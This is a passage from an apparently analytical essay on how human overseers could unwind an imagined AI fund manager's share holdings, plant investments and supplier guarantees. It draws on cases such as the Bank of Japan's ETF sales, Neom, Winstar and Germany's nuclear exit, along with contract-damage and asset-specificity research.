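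Meanwhile, the holding's value rose by about half in the year after the Bank decided to sell, from about 75 trillion yen to 113.1 trillion at the end of September 2026. Two months later, *Unrealized Profit on BOJ-Held ETFs Hits Record High* (2026) reported a record paper profit.

Investors barely reacted to the faster pace. Japan's Nikkei share index had already been down 3 percent that morning because of worldwide selling of technology shares. Its loss narrowed to about 2 percent in the afternoon and ended at 2.44 percent, according to 金融界's *日本央行意外加速抛售ETF，股市为何反而解读为正面信号？* (2026). In Gabaix and Koijen's calibrated model, investors discount expected future sales at 16 percent a year, so sales decades away hardly affect today's price. By a rough calculation from this model, if the Bank owned 5 percent of the market, as it did in 2018, finishing the sales in 43 years instead of 112 should have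 lowered prices by about 2 percent at once. No such drop is visible, which counts a little against a multiplier as high as 5, but the technology news could easily have hidden an effect of this size.

A public owner does not necessarily need 43 years to sell. The Bank chose its own pace, was under no pressure to raise cash, and later nearly tripled it without visible trouble. Nobody knows how much faster it could have sold. In the example, private holders trade 667 a year. If the fund limited its sales to 0.1 percent of that, as the Bank will, selling the 40 would take 60 years. At 10 percent of trading, a limit that many large investors use for a single company's shares, it would take about seven months.

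The Bank's caution is still informative because the imagined fund would have the same motives, only stronger. An institution that is responsible for a market's stability and owns a lot of what it would be selling has two reasons to sell slowly. It also has to sell in public. Katagiri, Shino and Takahashi (2022) found in *The announcement effects of a change in the Bank of Japan’s ETF* that when the Bank announced in 2021 that it would stop buying ETFs tied to certain indexes, shares in those indexes fell immediately.

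### Three days in January 2008

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up about 50 billion euros of unauthorized bets on European share indexes. The bank sold them in secret over three days. On the first day, the European market fell as much as 9.44 percent below its previous close.

The bank maintained that its trades had not seriously moved prices, since they never exceeded 8 percent of turnover on any one exchange. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) disputes this. The usual rule, that selling 1 percent of a market lowers it by at most 1 percent, gives a fall of 0.43 percent, while the paper's formula gives 10.79 percent.

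Kyle and Obizhaeva get the larger figure by measuring time in trades instead of days. A new investor with a sizeable order might arrive every four minutes in a modest single stock, and about every second in a whole national market. One day in the national market therefore corresponds to about 225 days in the single stock, so selling a given fraction of a day's volume is a much bigger event in the national market. They also let the price fall in proportion to the amount sold, because under a square-root law large sales move prices too little to explain a crash.

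The formula's match for 2008 is impressive but partly lucky, because markets were falling worldwide that week and an American holiday had made trading thin. The same formula gives a 46 percent fall for the crash of 1929, when the actual fall was 25 percent, and a 0.61 percent fall for the brief "flash crash" of May 2010, when the actual fall was 5.12 percent. It is better for judging whether a sale could move prices significantly than for predicting how far they would fall.

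Even so, the hurried sale recovered most of the money. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that the liquidation cost 2.7 to 3.3 billion euros, or about 6 percent of the position, so the recoverable share after three days was about 0.94. The bank's reported loss of 6.3 billion also includes losses on the bets before the selling began. But the bank was selling the equivalent of 0.43 percent of the European stock market to investors who owned practically all the rest. The imagined fund's 40 is 2.4 percent of its market, and its potential buyers own well under half of that market.

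### When an exchange cancels the trades

A sale to somebody else at today's price leaves the original purchase in place. Very occasionally, an institution wipes out the purchase itself.

On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne, as traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy. The exchange stopped trading and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It feared that some of its members could not meet the payments required at the new price and would go bankrupt.

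The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street had sold at the high prices, and together they sued for about 470 million dollars. The High Court in London ruled in November 2023 that the exchange had acted lawfully, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024.

The exchange could cancel the trades because it had a complete record of them, its rules let it cancel without the traders' consent, and the trades were only hours old. But some people had already acted on them. Anyone who had sold nickel in London to balance a purchase elsewhere was left with only the purchase.

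A parliament could pass a law cancelling the AI manager's share purchases, but after up to three years it would be taking away houses and businesses that people had bought after selling their shares in good faith. Cancellation might work as an emergency measure to reverse the last few hours of trading, but it would not help with a policy that the overseers come to regret after three years.

### Keeping the shares and changing what the firms do

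All of this assumes the fund has to sell, but an owner of nearly the whole market may not need to. If the overseers think the industry is growing too fast, they can keep the shares and have the company boards, which the fund elects, cancel the expansion.

This objection is mostly right for the 40 in existing shares, because trading them neither builds nor dismantles anything. The economic effect depends on what the companies do next, which the fund influences more through its votes than through its trades. The fund can raise the cash from dividends. If its 1,000 earns 5 percent a year after replacing worn-out equipment, that comes to 50 a year, so the companies could pay out 40 in less than ten months without anybody selling a share. That money would then be unavailable for other uses, whether new investment by the same companies or public spending that the dividends already support.

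Private shareholders own the other 40 percent, which limits how the fund can use its votes. Company law generally requires directors to consider the interests of all shareholders. A board that closed a profitable plant to help the fund's other companies could expect a lawsuit from people who owned shares only in that company. The fund could buy out the private shareholders first, but it would have to spend more money on the industry it wants to leave.

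If the AI manager used to instruct thousands of boards, the overseers also need people or another system to decide how to vote from the day of the override. The Bank of Japan has largely avoided this decision by leaving its votes to the companies that run its ETFs. CEP's *The Bank of Japan Must Define a Strategy for Its ETF Holdings* argues that this supports the status quo, and that owning shares for a century requires a clear policy on using them. Voting also can't undo investments the companies have already made, such as building plants.

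Some overseers may object to the fund's size because they think one institution, human or AI, controls too much of the economy. Using that control more actively would make their problem worse, but they could give shares to citizens instead. *日銀が ETF 売却を開始* (ニッセイ基礎研究所, 2025) proposes something along these lines for Japan, with the Bank of Japan passing its ETFs to a public body and the benefits going to the population.

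A giveaway needs no buyers, so the transfer itself does not push prices down. If the citizens keep their shares, none reach the market. If they sell half of the 40 to pay for cars and kitchens, 20 leaves the stock market and, with a multiplier of 5, prices fall by about 6 percent. The fund would have no control over the timing.

Giving shares to households to correct a purchase is much harder to reverse than the purchase itself. The fund can sell shares it has bought, though slowly and at some cost. It could recover shares from millions of households only by buying them back at whatever price the households accepted, or by persuading parliament to confiscate them.

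## What happens to plant and projects when the plan changes

The 35 that the AI manager put into new plant is harder to recover than an investment in shares, because the plant may be poorly suited to its next use, whereas a share is as useful to its next owner as to its last.

Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value outside the use it was bought or built for. A delivery van has little, because thousands of firms could use it, while a railway to a single mine has a lot, because nobody needs the line once the mine shuts. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) describes a wind tunnel, capable of 270 miles per hour, that a company outside the aerospace industry bought and rented out at $900 an hour to designers of bicycle helmets and to architects studying how air moves between buildings. Most of these customers needed only gentle winds, so the high speeds were worth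 nothing to them.

Money spent on half-built works is harder to recover. Steel cut and welded for one building is worth its scrap price minus the cost of taking it apart. Poured foundations have no value anywhere else and may lower the price of the land under them. An unfinished plant can therefore be worth less than the materials that went into it.

### Three aircraft plants at auction

American military spending on aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to its 1977 level by 1995. Many plants in southern California closed. Ramey and Shapiro obtained sale records from three of these plants, which had made aircraft and missiles and were owned by different companies. More than 1,000 buyers paid a total of $18.7 million for over 20,000 lots, ranging from metal-cutting machines to cafeteria chairs.

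Used machines often sell cheaply because buyers suspect that the owner is getting rid of the bad ones. That was less of a worry here. The plants closed because the Cold War had ended, and they were selling everything.

One plant also supplied the original prices of its most valuable machines. Ramey and Shapiro adjusted these for inflation and age, excluded two unusual structures, and compared the results with what buyers paid. The remaining 127 lots sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Because the adjustment already allowed for ageing, the other 72 cents were a loss beyond ordinary wear.

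The loss was larger for more specialized equipment. A forklift resold the day after its purchase would fetch an estimated 59 percent of its price, and an ordinary machine tool 38 percent. A profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts large sections of wing or fuselage, would fetch 17 percent. The sample held only six lots of forklifts and seven of profilers, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures. The two structures left out of the average, which had to be taken apart and reassembled elsewhere, sold at a discount of about 96 percent.

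At the two plants that had fully closed, the owners sold no buildings. Many owners demolish old factories because bringing them up to environmental standards, for example by removing asbestos, often costs more than a buyer would pay.

Aerospace companies bought 24 percent of the equipment by value, although they account for less than 1 percent of American spending on new equipment. They paid about 40 percent more than outsiders for comparable machines. Finding these buyers took time. The plant with a cash-rich owner spent four months negotiating private sales before it auctioned what was left, and 32 percent of its sales went to aerospace firms. Aerospace firms bought less than 5 percent of the equipment from a plant that held only auctions and whose owner was deep in debt. The two plants had similar equipment, so Ramey and Shapiro attributed the difference to the indebted owner's impatience.

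The 28 cents also leaves out the years when the machines were underused. At the plant with the best records, output fell by three quarters over the four years before the sale. In an earlier slump, one of the plants ran at very low output for almost a decade without selling any machines. Keeping them may have been sensible, since an owner who expects to lose most of a machine's value by selling it has good reason to wait for demand to return.

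The workers' wages fell by much less than the machines' value. Unlike a profiler, a machinist can learn to make something else. Ramey and Shapiro cite a study of Californian aerospace workers by the research organization Rand, which found that wages fell by an average of 4 to 5 percent among those who left their employer and then held a job in the state in every quarter. That average leaves out people who spent time unemployed or moved away, and some of the workers it includes lost far more.

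Losses in other industries may be larger or smaller than in aerospace. Aerospace was shrinking fast, which held prices down, but its equipment was easy to sell to other industries. An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that it scored 10 out of 10 on this measure, while steel scored 2. Losses were much smaller for airliners in a growing market. Across 391 sales of used aircraft, mostly from one airline to another, the loss beyond ageing was about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

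### Recovery rates across industries

An American company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code stays in business, but it must by law report what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold everything, usually over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers often visit the sites to make these estimates. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, by Kermani and Ma, collects the estimates from about 400 cases filed between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, property, plant and equipment would fetch 35 percent of book value (cost minus depreciation).

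The table applies some of their rates to a new plant that cost 35:

| Industry | Recovery rate | Value recovered from 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation services | 62% | 21.7 |
| Electricity and gas | 50% | 17.5 |
| Primary metals | 43% | 15.1 |
| Average industry | 35% | 12.3 |
| Chemicals | 24% | 8.4 |
| Clothing shops | 8% | 2.8 |
| Car dealers | 4% | 1.4 |

Clothing shops do badly because they rent most of their premises and mainly own the fittings. Metals do better than the auction expert's low score for steel suggests, perhaps because the appraisers count sales to other metal producers.

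Kermani and Ma found that recovery rates are lower for equipment that is expensive to move, custom-made, or quick to wear out. Wear matters because equipment loses value while the seller looks for a buyer. These physical traits explain nearly 40 percent of the differences between industries. If the pattern held for equipment with no transport cost, customization or wear, the recovery rate would be about 100 percent.

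The rates are appraisals, and they could be too low because a company that wants its creditors to accept a reorganization has some reason to make liquidation look bad. But they are consistent with prices from real auctions, including the aerospace plant auctions, and with the 30 percent that lenders typically assume for industrial plant. They also leave out overheads of 5 to 10 percent of the proceeds, which makes them slightly too high.

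A single company can recover much less than the average. The chemicals company Lyondell had plant and equipment on its books at $9.4 billion. In its liquidation analysis, it estimated that they would sell for $1.6 billion, or 17 percent of their book value, and that selling them would cost another $158 million.

Breaking up a business is usually the worst way to leave it. The median bankrupt company in the data was worth about twice as much running as in pieces. Overseers who only want the fund out of an industry should therefore try to sell a working plant with its staff and customers, though such a sale would not shrink the industry.

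### When the fund owns the likely buyers

A used machine can also sell for a low price because its likely buyers are short of money. *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) argues that a distressed firm's natural buyers are its rivals, who know how to run the equipment and have work for it. But the same problems that hurt the seller have often hurt its rivals, so they cannot raise the money. The equipment then goes to outsiders, who offer less because they must hire people to run it and fear overpaying for something they do not understand. The price can fall well below what the equipment is worth in its best use.

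Kermani and Ma found a small effect in this direction. When an industry's sales grow 10 percentage points faster, its recovery rate is about 1.5 points higher. For a plant that cost 35, that adds about 0.5 to the amount recovered. Waiting for a better year would therefore change little in an ordinary slump. But an order from the majority owner to shrink a whole industry could be a much bigger shock than any in their data.

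The imagined fund probably controls many of the rivals too, so it can solve the problem of rivals who cannot pay by lending them the money or by arranging for one of its companies to pass a machine to another without an auction. This may put the machine to better use, but it gives the fund no extra cash for housing or pensions. If one company sells a machine to another for 12, and the fund owns 60 percent of both, its share of the receipts and its share of the bill are both 7.2.

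The price still matters to the other shareholders. Those in the selling company will complain if it is too low, and those in the buying company if it is too high. With few independent bidders, nobody can easily show what a fair price would have been.

Owning rival companies does not give the fund a use for unwanted plant. In an ordinary market, a rival that thinks the seller is too pessimistic can buy the plant, and sometimes the rival is right. But when the overseers decide that the country has too much of an industry, their decision binds every company the fund controls, which leaves only private and foreign buyers. Those buyers may hesitate because the industry's largest owner has just decided to shrink it and could also buy less from it.

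How much the fund can recover therefore depends heavily on whether other industries can use the equipment. It could move forklifts from a cancelled chemical works to a housing project within weeks, but it could move the reactors only to another chemical works, and the overseers want fewer chemical works.

### Whether to finish a mistake

Suppose the 35 went into a single plant that is still unfinished when the override comes. Selling everything on the site would bring in 10, close to the 28 cents per dollar from the aerospace auctions, and finishing would cost another 20. The overseers should finish the plant if

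V − c > S

where V is what the finished plant would be worth, c is the remaining cost, and S is the value of the unfinished plant in its best other use. Here that use is scrap.

The rule leaves out the 35 already spent because that amount is the same whichever way they decide. If they stop now, a sale would recover 10 of it, and the other 25 is a sunk cost.

| | Finished plant worth 35 | Finished plant worth 28 |
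|---|---|---|
| Finish it (V − 20) | 15 | 8 |
| Stop and sell | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Finish | Abandon |
| Loss on the whole project | 20 | 25 |

Nobody should have started the plant if it costs 55 in total and would be worth only 35 when finished. The overseers should still complete it, because finishing it loses 20 in total and abandoning it loses 25. Even if they are right about the industry, cancelling every project in it would waste 5 on this plant.

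Before construction began, the plant would have had to be worth 55 to justify building it. Spending the 35 lowered this break-even value to 30, whether or not the spending was wise.

The answer is sensitive to the estimates. If the remaining work on the plant worth 35 costs 26 instead of 20, finishing yields only 9, and the overseers should have stopped. They need cost figures from somebody other than the builders or the AI manager that proposed the project, particularly because people tend to be reluctant to abandon what they have already paid for. Damages owed to contractors favor finishing. If stopping means paying 3 in damages, it yields 7, and the overseers should finish even the plant worth 28.

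A universal owner also has to subtract from V whatever the finished plant would take from its other holdings. Suppose the plant would be worth 35 on its own, but 10 of that would come from taking customers away from factories the fund already owns in full. The plant then adds only 25 to the fund. Finishing it yields 5 after the remaining costs, less than abandoning it would, so the overseers should abandon it. An independent company with no other factories would count the full 35 and finish the plant.

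The overseers could also pause the project and pay to keep the site safe while they find out more. A pause is worth the cost only if they might learn something that would change their minds.

### Neom and the Line

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is more like the imagined fund than Norway's is, because it builds on a huge scale at home. According to MEED's *PIF’s 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026), PIF has more than $900 billion in assets and says it invested over $199 billion in new Saudi projects between 2021 and 2025. It owns Neom, the development best known for the Line, a planned city inside a 160-kilometre steel and glass structure.

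In April 2026 PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said that the Line had lost its priority and that Saudi Arabia did not need to have it by 2030, the year first set for its opening phase. He denied that PIF had cancelled any projects. In October, however, two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that a stadium inside the Line, meant for the 2034 football World Cup, had been shelved indefinitely, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026). At Trojena, Neom's mountain resort, several construction contracts have been cancelled, and the resort has lost the Asian Winter Games, as MEED reported.

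The stadium was to sit high inside the Line, seat 46,000 people and cost $2.5 billion. Its design is useless without the structure around it. When parts of a large plan depend on each other like this, cancelling one may destroy the value of others that were sound in themselves. The World Cup stadium in Al Khobar, by contrast, does not depend on a surrounding structure and is due for completion by the end of 2026.

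PIF's published figures give little indication of how much of the money is recoverable. At the end of 2024 PIF valued its giant domestic projects at $56.2 billion, 12.4 percent less than a year earlier, a write-down of about $8 billion. This fall is not comparable with the 65 percent loss that appraisers expect when an average company sells off its plant. PIF values the projects with internal models of their future income, according to vision2030.pages.dev, an unofficial website about the Saudi programme. That income depends on somebody finishing the projects and using them, whereas appraisers calculate a liquidation value on the assumption that nobody will. The write-down also came more than a year before the governor said that the Line had lost its priority.

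The following year's accounts are no more specific. DealStreetAsia's *Saudi PIF annualised total shareholder returns fall to 5.8%* reports that PIF's average annual return since 2017 fell to 5.8 percent, from 7.2 percent a year earlier, and that the fund attributed this partly to lower valuations of some assets. PIF does not publish detailed write-down assumptions for individual projects, according to vision2030.pages.dev, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the investment in the Line is recoverable.

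The same website reports $50 billion of spending and 2.4 kilometres of foundations. The spending figure is rough, comes from a weak source, and probably includes other parts of Neom. If the foundations are anything like that short, the full design should clearly be abandoned under the rule for unfinished projects. The works may be worth nothing as scrap, but nearly all of the cost of a 160-kilometre structure is still to come, and the finished city would have to be worth more than that. The decision is less clear for the plant in the example because the fund has already paid 35 of the 55.

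PIF has kept Neom as one of six areas in its strategy for 2026 to 2030. MEED expects the spending to centre on Neom's port and the industrial zone around it. Zawya's *NEOM infrastructure set to draw global investments in Saudi Arabia* reports that Neom's deputy chief executive has held up its $9 billion green hydrogen project as a model of partnership. A port can handle cargo and a hydrogen plant can sell fuel even if nobody ever lives in the Line, so one would expect these parts to survive. Keeping them does not recover the money spent on the Line's foundations.

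Spending did not stop quickly either. Reuters reported in 2025 that PIF was turning from giant projects to investments that would pay off sooner. *Public Investment Fund* (Arab News, 2026) similarly describes the new strategy as a move from large injections of capital to returns and efficiency. Yet PIF's property, plant and equipment grew by 6.3 percent in 2025, to about $115 billion, and its borrowing grew by 27 percent. MEED links the growth in these assets to continued spending on real estate and giant projects. Some of that spending was presumably deliberate, since Saudi Arabia still has stadiums to build.

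PIF also changed course under pressure. The war with Iran has disrupted Saudi energy shipments, and the government expects a larger deficit than it planned. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who made Neom a centrepiece of his economic programme, chairs the board that approved the new strategy. He may find it easier to call the Line delayed than a mistake. Overseers who inherited a project from an AI manager would have less reason to defend it, but they would still have to deal with its contracted builders and suppliers.

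## Promises to firms, and the price of breaking them

The remaining 15 of the AI manager's 90 is in purchase guarantees to private suppliers. Firms have already acted on these promises, even though little of the money may have left the fund yet. One supplier hired engineers and borrowed from its bank against the guarantee to build a production line, and a smaller company bought tools to make parts for that line. If the overseers cancel the guarantee, the supplier, the bank and the smaller company can all lose money, although they kept their side of the bargain and had no say in the AI manager's strategy.

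Other promises have the same effect. A long supply contract may lead a mining company to sink a new shaft. If a fund pledges to pay into a project over several years, the other partners may pay for the first half because they expect the fund to pay for the second.

### What the fund owes a supplier

When a party breaks a contract, a court usually makes it pay damages. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Open Casebook's *Remedies* reprints. Damages can put the injured party either where it would be if it had never signed the contract (reliance damages) or where it would be if the other side had kept its promise (expectation damages).

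Suppose, for simplicity, that one supplier holds all the guarantees, which total 15. It has spent 10, needs to spend 3 more before it can deliver, and would have earned a profit of 2. If the fund cancels now, the supplier can recover 3 by selling its equipment.

| | Reliance damages | Expectation damages |
|---|---|---|
| Where the supplier should end up | 0, as if it had never signed | 2, the profit it would have made |
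| Spent so far | −10 | −10 |
| Salvage | +3 | +3 |
| Damages the fund pays | 7 | 9 |
| What the fund frees from the 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Recoverable share | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The Restatement's formula also gives 9. It starts with the 15 that the supplier will not receive, then subtracts the 3 the supplier no longer has to spend and the 3 it gets from salvage. The country has lost 7 of the 9 for good, in labour and materials. The other 2 is a transfer from the fund to the supplier.

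Courts normally award expectation damages, but the supplier has to prove its lost profit with reasonable certainty. That may be hard in a new industry, and a court that finds the proof too weak may award only the 7.

Expectation and reliance damages both depend on how far the work has gone. Cancelling on the day of signing would have cost the fund 2 in expectation damages and nothing in reliance damages. In one of the Restatement's examples, a builder agrees to put up a $100,000 building that will cost $90,000. If the customer backs out before work starts, the builder's expectation damages are $10,000. If the customer backs out after the builder has spent $60,000 on work with no salvage value, those damages rise to $70,000.

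The supplier can't claim for losses it could have avoided by finding another customer, but the search can be expensive. In *Crabby's v. Hamilton*, a 2008 Missouri case, buyers backed out of a $290,000 deal for a restaurant. The owner took almost a year to sell it to somebody else for $235,000, and claimed the price difference plus the taxes, utilities and mortgage interest that built up in the meantime. The owner won $95,547. The fund's supplier might have to search longer, because the fund controls many of its other possible customers.

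Damages also don't compensate everyone harmed by a cancellation. The parts maker has a contract with the supplier but not with the fund. The engineers may get a few weeks' notice. Cancellation costs the fund 9, but the harm to everyone else could be greater.

### Why firms need promises that bind

The supplier's bargaining position is weakest once it has spent the 10. It would then finish the job for any price above 6, since 6 covers the 3 it still has to spend and the 3 it could get for its equipment if it quit. A fund that could cancel freely might threaten to leave and push the price down from 15 to just over 6. Economists call this the hold-up problem. After one side has invested in something worth most to a particular partner, that partner can demand better terms.

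*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to show how one party to a deal can exploit the other's investment. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the owner's costs. The next best customer at that site would pay $3,500. The publisher can claim that business is bad, cut its payment to just over $3,500 and still get its pages printed, costing the owner up to $2,000 a day. The paper builds on work by the economist Oliver Williamson, who had described how a firm with many possible partners before a deal may have very few afterwards.

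The owner of the press can also make the threat. A newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales, so the press owner can demand more money by threatening to remove the press, even if doing so would be illegal. A supplier whose parts keep one of the fund's factories running could also demand more money by threatening to withhold them.

People who expect this behaviour protect themselves in wasteful ways. Klein and colleagues predict that they will keep standby equipment and larger inventories, and above all make less specialized investments. In the fund's case, some suppliers would build nothing, and others might set up a general workshop instead of a line designed for the job. The workshop would be easier to resell, as the aerospace auctions suggest, but would probably make the parts more slowly and at a higher cost.

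The main objection to making everything the AI manager does reversible is that a promise is useful to the fund because the fund can't easily take it back. If the overseers could cancel every commitment without penalty, firms would build less for the fund or charge it more.

The fund can keep the right to leave if it pays the supplier when it cancels. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a one in five chance that the fund will cancel after the supplier has spent the 10, and it wants an average profit of 2, as before. The table shows the price the supplier would need for different exit payments.

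| Payment if the fund cancels | Price the supplier needs | What the fund pays on average | The fund gains by cancelling if the output is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.25 | 13.8 | 17.25 |
| 7 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 13.8 | 6 |

The fund pays the same on average in every row, so free cancellation saves it nothing: the price already includes a charge for that freedom. The exit payment does affect when the fund is tempted to cancel. Finishing uses up resources worth 6, so the fund should cancel only if the output is worth less than that. With an exit payment of 9, the fund gains by cancelling only in those cases. With no exit payment, it would gain by cancelling even if the output were worth 17.

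The first row is also too optimistic. A fund that gains by cancelling so often will probably cancel more than one time in five, and suppliers who realize this will raise their prices further or refuse to sign. An exit payment of 9 also removes the hold-up threat, because 9 is the difference between the promised 15 and the 6 that the supplier could be forced to accept.

Requiring the fund to pay compensation when it cancels does not solve everything. The two sides have to estimate the supplier's losses, and a supplier guaranteed its profit has little reason to slow its spending when it suspects that the fund will cancel. The payment also does not automatically reach the parts maker. But it answers most of the objection, which is to letting the fund cancel for free.

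The fund could avoid the bargaining by buying the supplier. Klein and colleagues expect common ownership to become more attractive as equipment becomes more specialized, because contracts that cover every possibility get too expensive. Undoing the investment would then mean disposing of a specialized plant instead of breaking a promise, and the fund would own even more of the economy.

### The American savings banks

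In the 1980s, many American savings banks, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal agency that insured their deposits did not have enough money to close them all. The Supreme Court's opinion in *U.S. v. Winstar Corp* (1996) recounts that regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. In return, a buyer could record the amount by which the price exceeded the value of the failing thrift's assets as "goodwill" and count it toward the capital that regulators required the buyer to hold.

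Like the AI manager's purchase guarantees, the promise cost the government almost nothing when it was made. In 1989 Congress passed a law that ended the favorable treatment. This left many of the buyers with too little capital, and regulators seized some of them.

The government argued that it could not have signed away its power to change the law. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the new law prevented regulators from keeping their promises, but it held the government liable to the firms for damages because the contracts had placed the risk of a rule change on the government. Congress could still regulate the banks as it liked.

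The justices in the majority agreed on the result but not on all the reasons. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Kennedy, doubted that the government's special defence for its public acts added much to the ordinary rules of contract. Justice Breyer also put more weight on ordinary contract rules than on special protections for the state.

This ruling came seven years after the law. It settled who was liable but left other courts to decide the amounts. As late as 2005, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears such claims, upheld a damages award from the same crisis. It limited the damages to what the original contract allowed, although the plaintiffs argued that a later agreement entitled them to more.

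### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany reversed its nuclear power policy twice within a year. A 2002 law had capped how much more electricity each nuclear power station could produce before closing. In December 2010 a new government raised the caps enough to keep the stations open for about 12 more years on average. Three months later, a tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. By the end of July 2011, parliament had cancelled the increases and set a closing date for every station.

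The utilities sued. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had stopped the owners from using their property but had not acquired anything itself. The constitution's protection of property still required the state to treat owners who had relied on the law fairly.

The court held that Parliament could withdraw the 12 extra years without paying for the lost electricity, because it had granted them as a matter of policy and the companies had given nothing in return. The companies were entitled to compensation only for money they had invested between the December extension and the government's change of course in March. The electricity amounts from 2002 had stronger protection, because they were part of a compromise in which the companies accepted an end to nuclear power,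 and because two companies could no longer use up their share before the closing dates.

The companies could recover only wasted spending for the newer promise, but they could recover part of the value of what they had been promised under the older one. This is close to the difference between reliance and expectation damages, though the case was about constitutional rights, not breach of contract. A fund that gets something in return for a guarantee should probably expect to pay more for breaking it than for withdrawing a favour.

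Fixing the law took almost as long as the lawsuit. The court gave parliament until the end of June 2018, and parliament passed a compensation law that was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or confirmed in a binding way that approval was unnecessary. The Commission's staff sent only an informal assessment. The Federal Constitutional Court concluded in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway, because it required companies to try to sell their unused electricity allowances to competitors before they could know what terms they would have to accept.

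Meanwhile the Swedish state company Vattenfall had taken Germany to an international tribunal for investment disputes. According to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, Vattenfall began the case in 2012 and claimed 4.7 billion euros. It alleged that Germany had destroyed the value of its investment without taking it over, which is called indirect expropriation, and had breached its duty to treat foreign investors fairly.

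The government announced the outline of a settlement on 5 March 2021, as Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021) records. The German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* puts the total at about 2.428 billion euros. Clean Energy Wire gives the payment to each company, and Greentech Media explains what the payments were for:

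| Company | Payment (million euros) | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Electricity it could no longer produce |
| RWE | 880 | Electricity it could no longer produce, plus some investments |
| EnBW | 80 | Investments made after the 2010 extension |
| E.ON/PreussenElektra | 42.5 | Investments made after the 2010 extension |

Germany's environment ministry, the Bundesumweltministerium, valued the lost electricity at 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour. Lost electricity accounts for 860 million euros of RWE's payment, and wasted investments account for the other 20 million. Across the whole settlement, only about 6 percent was for wasted investments.

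Vattenfall received 30 percent of what it had claimed at the tribunal, and all four companies dropped their legal cases. None of the litigation had reversed the decision to leave nuclear power, but the state had to pay compensation, and the amount was not settled until ten years after Fukushima.

### Cancelling by law

The overseers might ask parliament to cancel the guarantees without compensation. A contract binds because the law enforces it, and parliament can change the law. A newly elected parliament would also lose much of its purpose if its predecessors could settle policy for decades by signing contracts. Courts therefore tend to let the state change course and focus on compensation. Whether parliament can also avoid paying compensation depends on the country's constitution and treaties. Vattenfall's foreign ownership gave it access to a tribunal that a purely German company could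 not have used.

Even if refusing to pay is legal, the next supplier will know about it. Suppose the fund saves the 9, and suppliers then expect a one in five chance that it will cancel again without paying. They will ask for 17.25 for work that used to cost 15. The AI manager has been signing guarantees for about 5 a year at the old prices, so the same work will now cost an extra 0.75 a year. If the fund never cancels again, the higher prices will use up the 9 it saved in 12 years.

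The damage may come slowly enough to tempt a government that faces an election in two years, but it is unlikely to stay within one industry. Construction companies, lenders and foreign investors may also start charging for the risk, and the fund does business with nearly all of them. Klein and colleagues note that the danger is obvious to anyone investing in politically unstable countries.

A customer that breaks its word ordinarily loses future business, and that risk does much to keep companies honest when lawsuits are slow. This fund faces less of that risk because it controls most of the economy and suppliers can't easily avoid it, though they can still invest less or invest abroad. The fund may therefore need legal limits on cancellation more than a smaller buyer would.

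### When an AI signed the contract

The overseers are unlikely to escape the guarantees by arguing that no human agreed to them. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a model law on automated contracting, which countries can adopt. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whatever the system does counts as the act of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected.

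Under an optional exception in the model law, the other side cannot rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. The exception might cover an order placed at a hundred times the normal price. It would not cover the guarantees that the fund's suppliers signed, which were ordinary and fitted three years of consistent investment. The overseers now think the strategy was wrong, but that does not mean the system malfunctioned.

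Companies can also agree their own rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, offers several versions of such rules. In one, a company can disown an "unexpected outcome" of its system only if it promptly notifies the other side. That could help overseers who catch a strange order the next morning, but it would not help with guarantees that are up to three years old.

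Legal scholars mostly agree that the user of an AI is bound by the contracts it makes, but they disagree about how to describe the AI. A human employee who signs for a company is the company's agent. Adrian McCullagh argues that an AI system cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person and cannot consent, own property or bear responsibility, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary of his article, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's current summary of agency law, also regards such systems as tools. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), she thinks some rules about agents could still help protect people who deal with AI systems.

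Mik doubts that the extra rules are needed, since a company is already responsible for its tools and customers may not see the software as separate from the company. A Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Maarten Herbosch also thinks AI agents require no fundamental change in the law. Lee (2025), however, wants to adapt agency rules to AI in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*.

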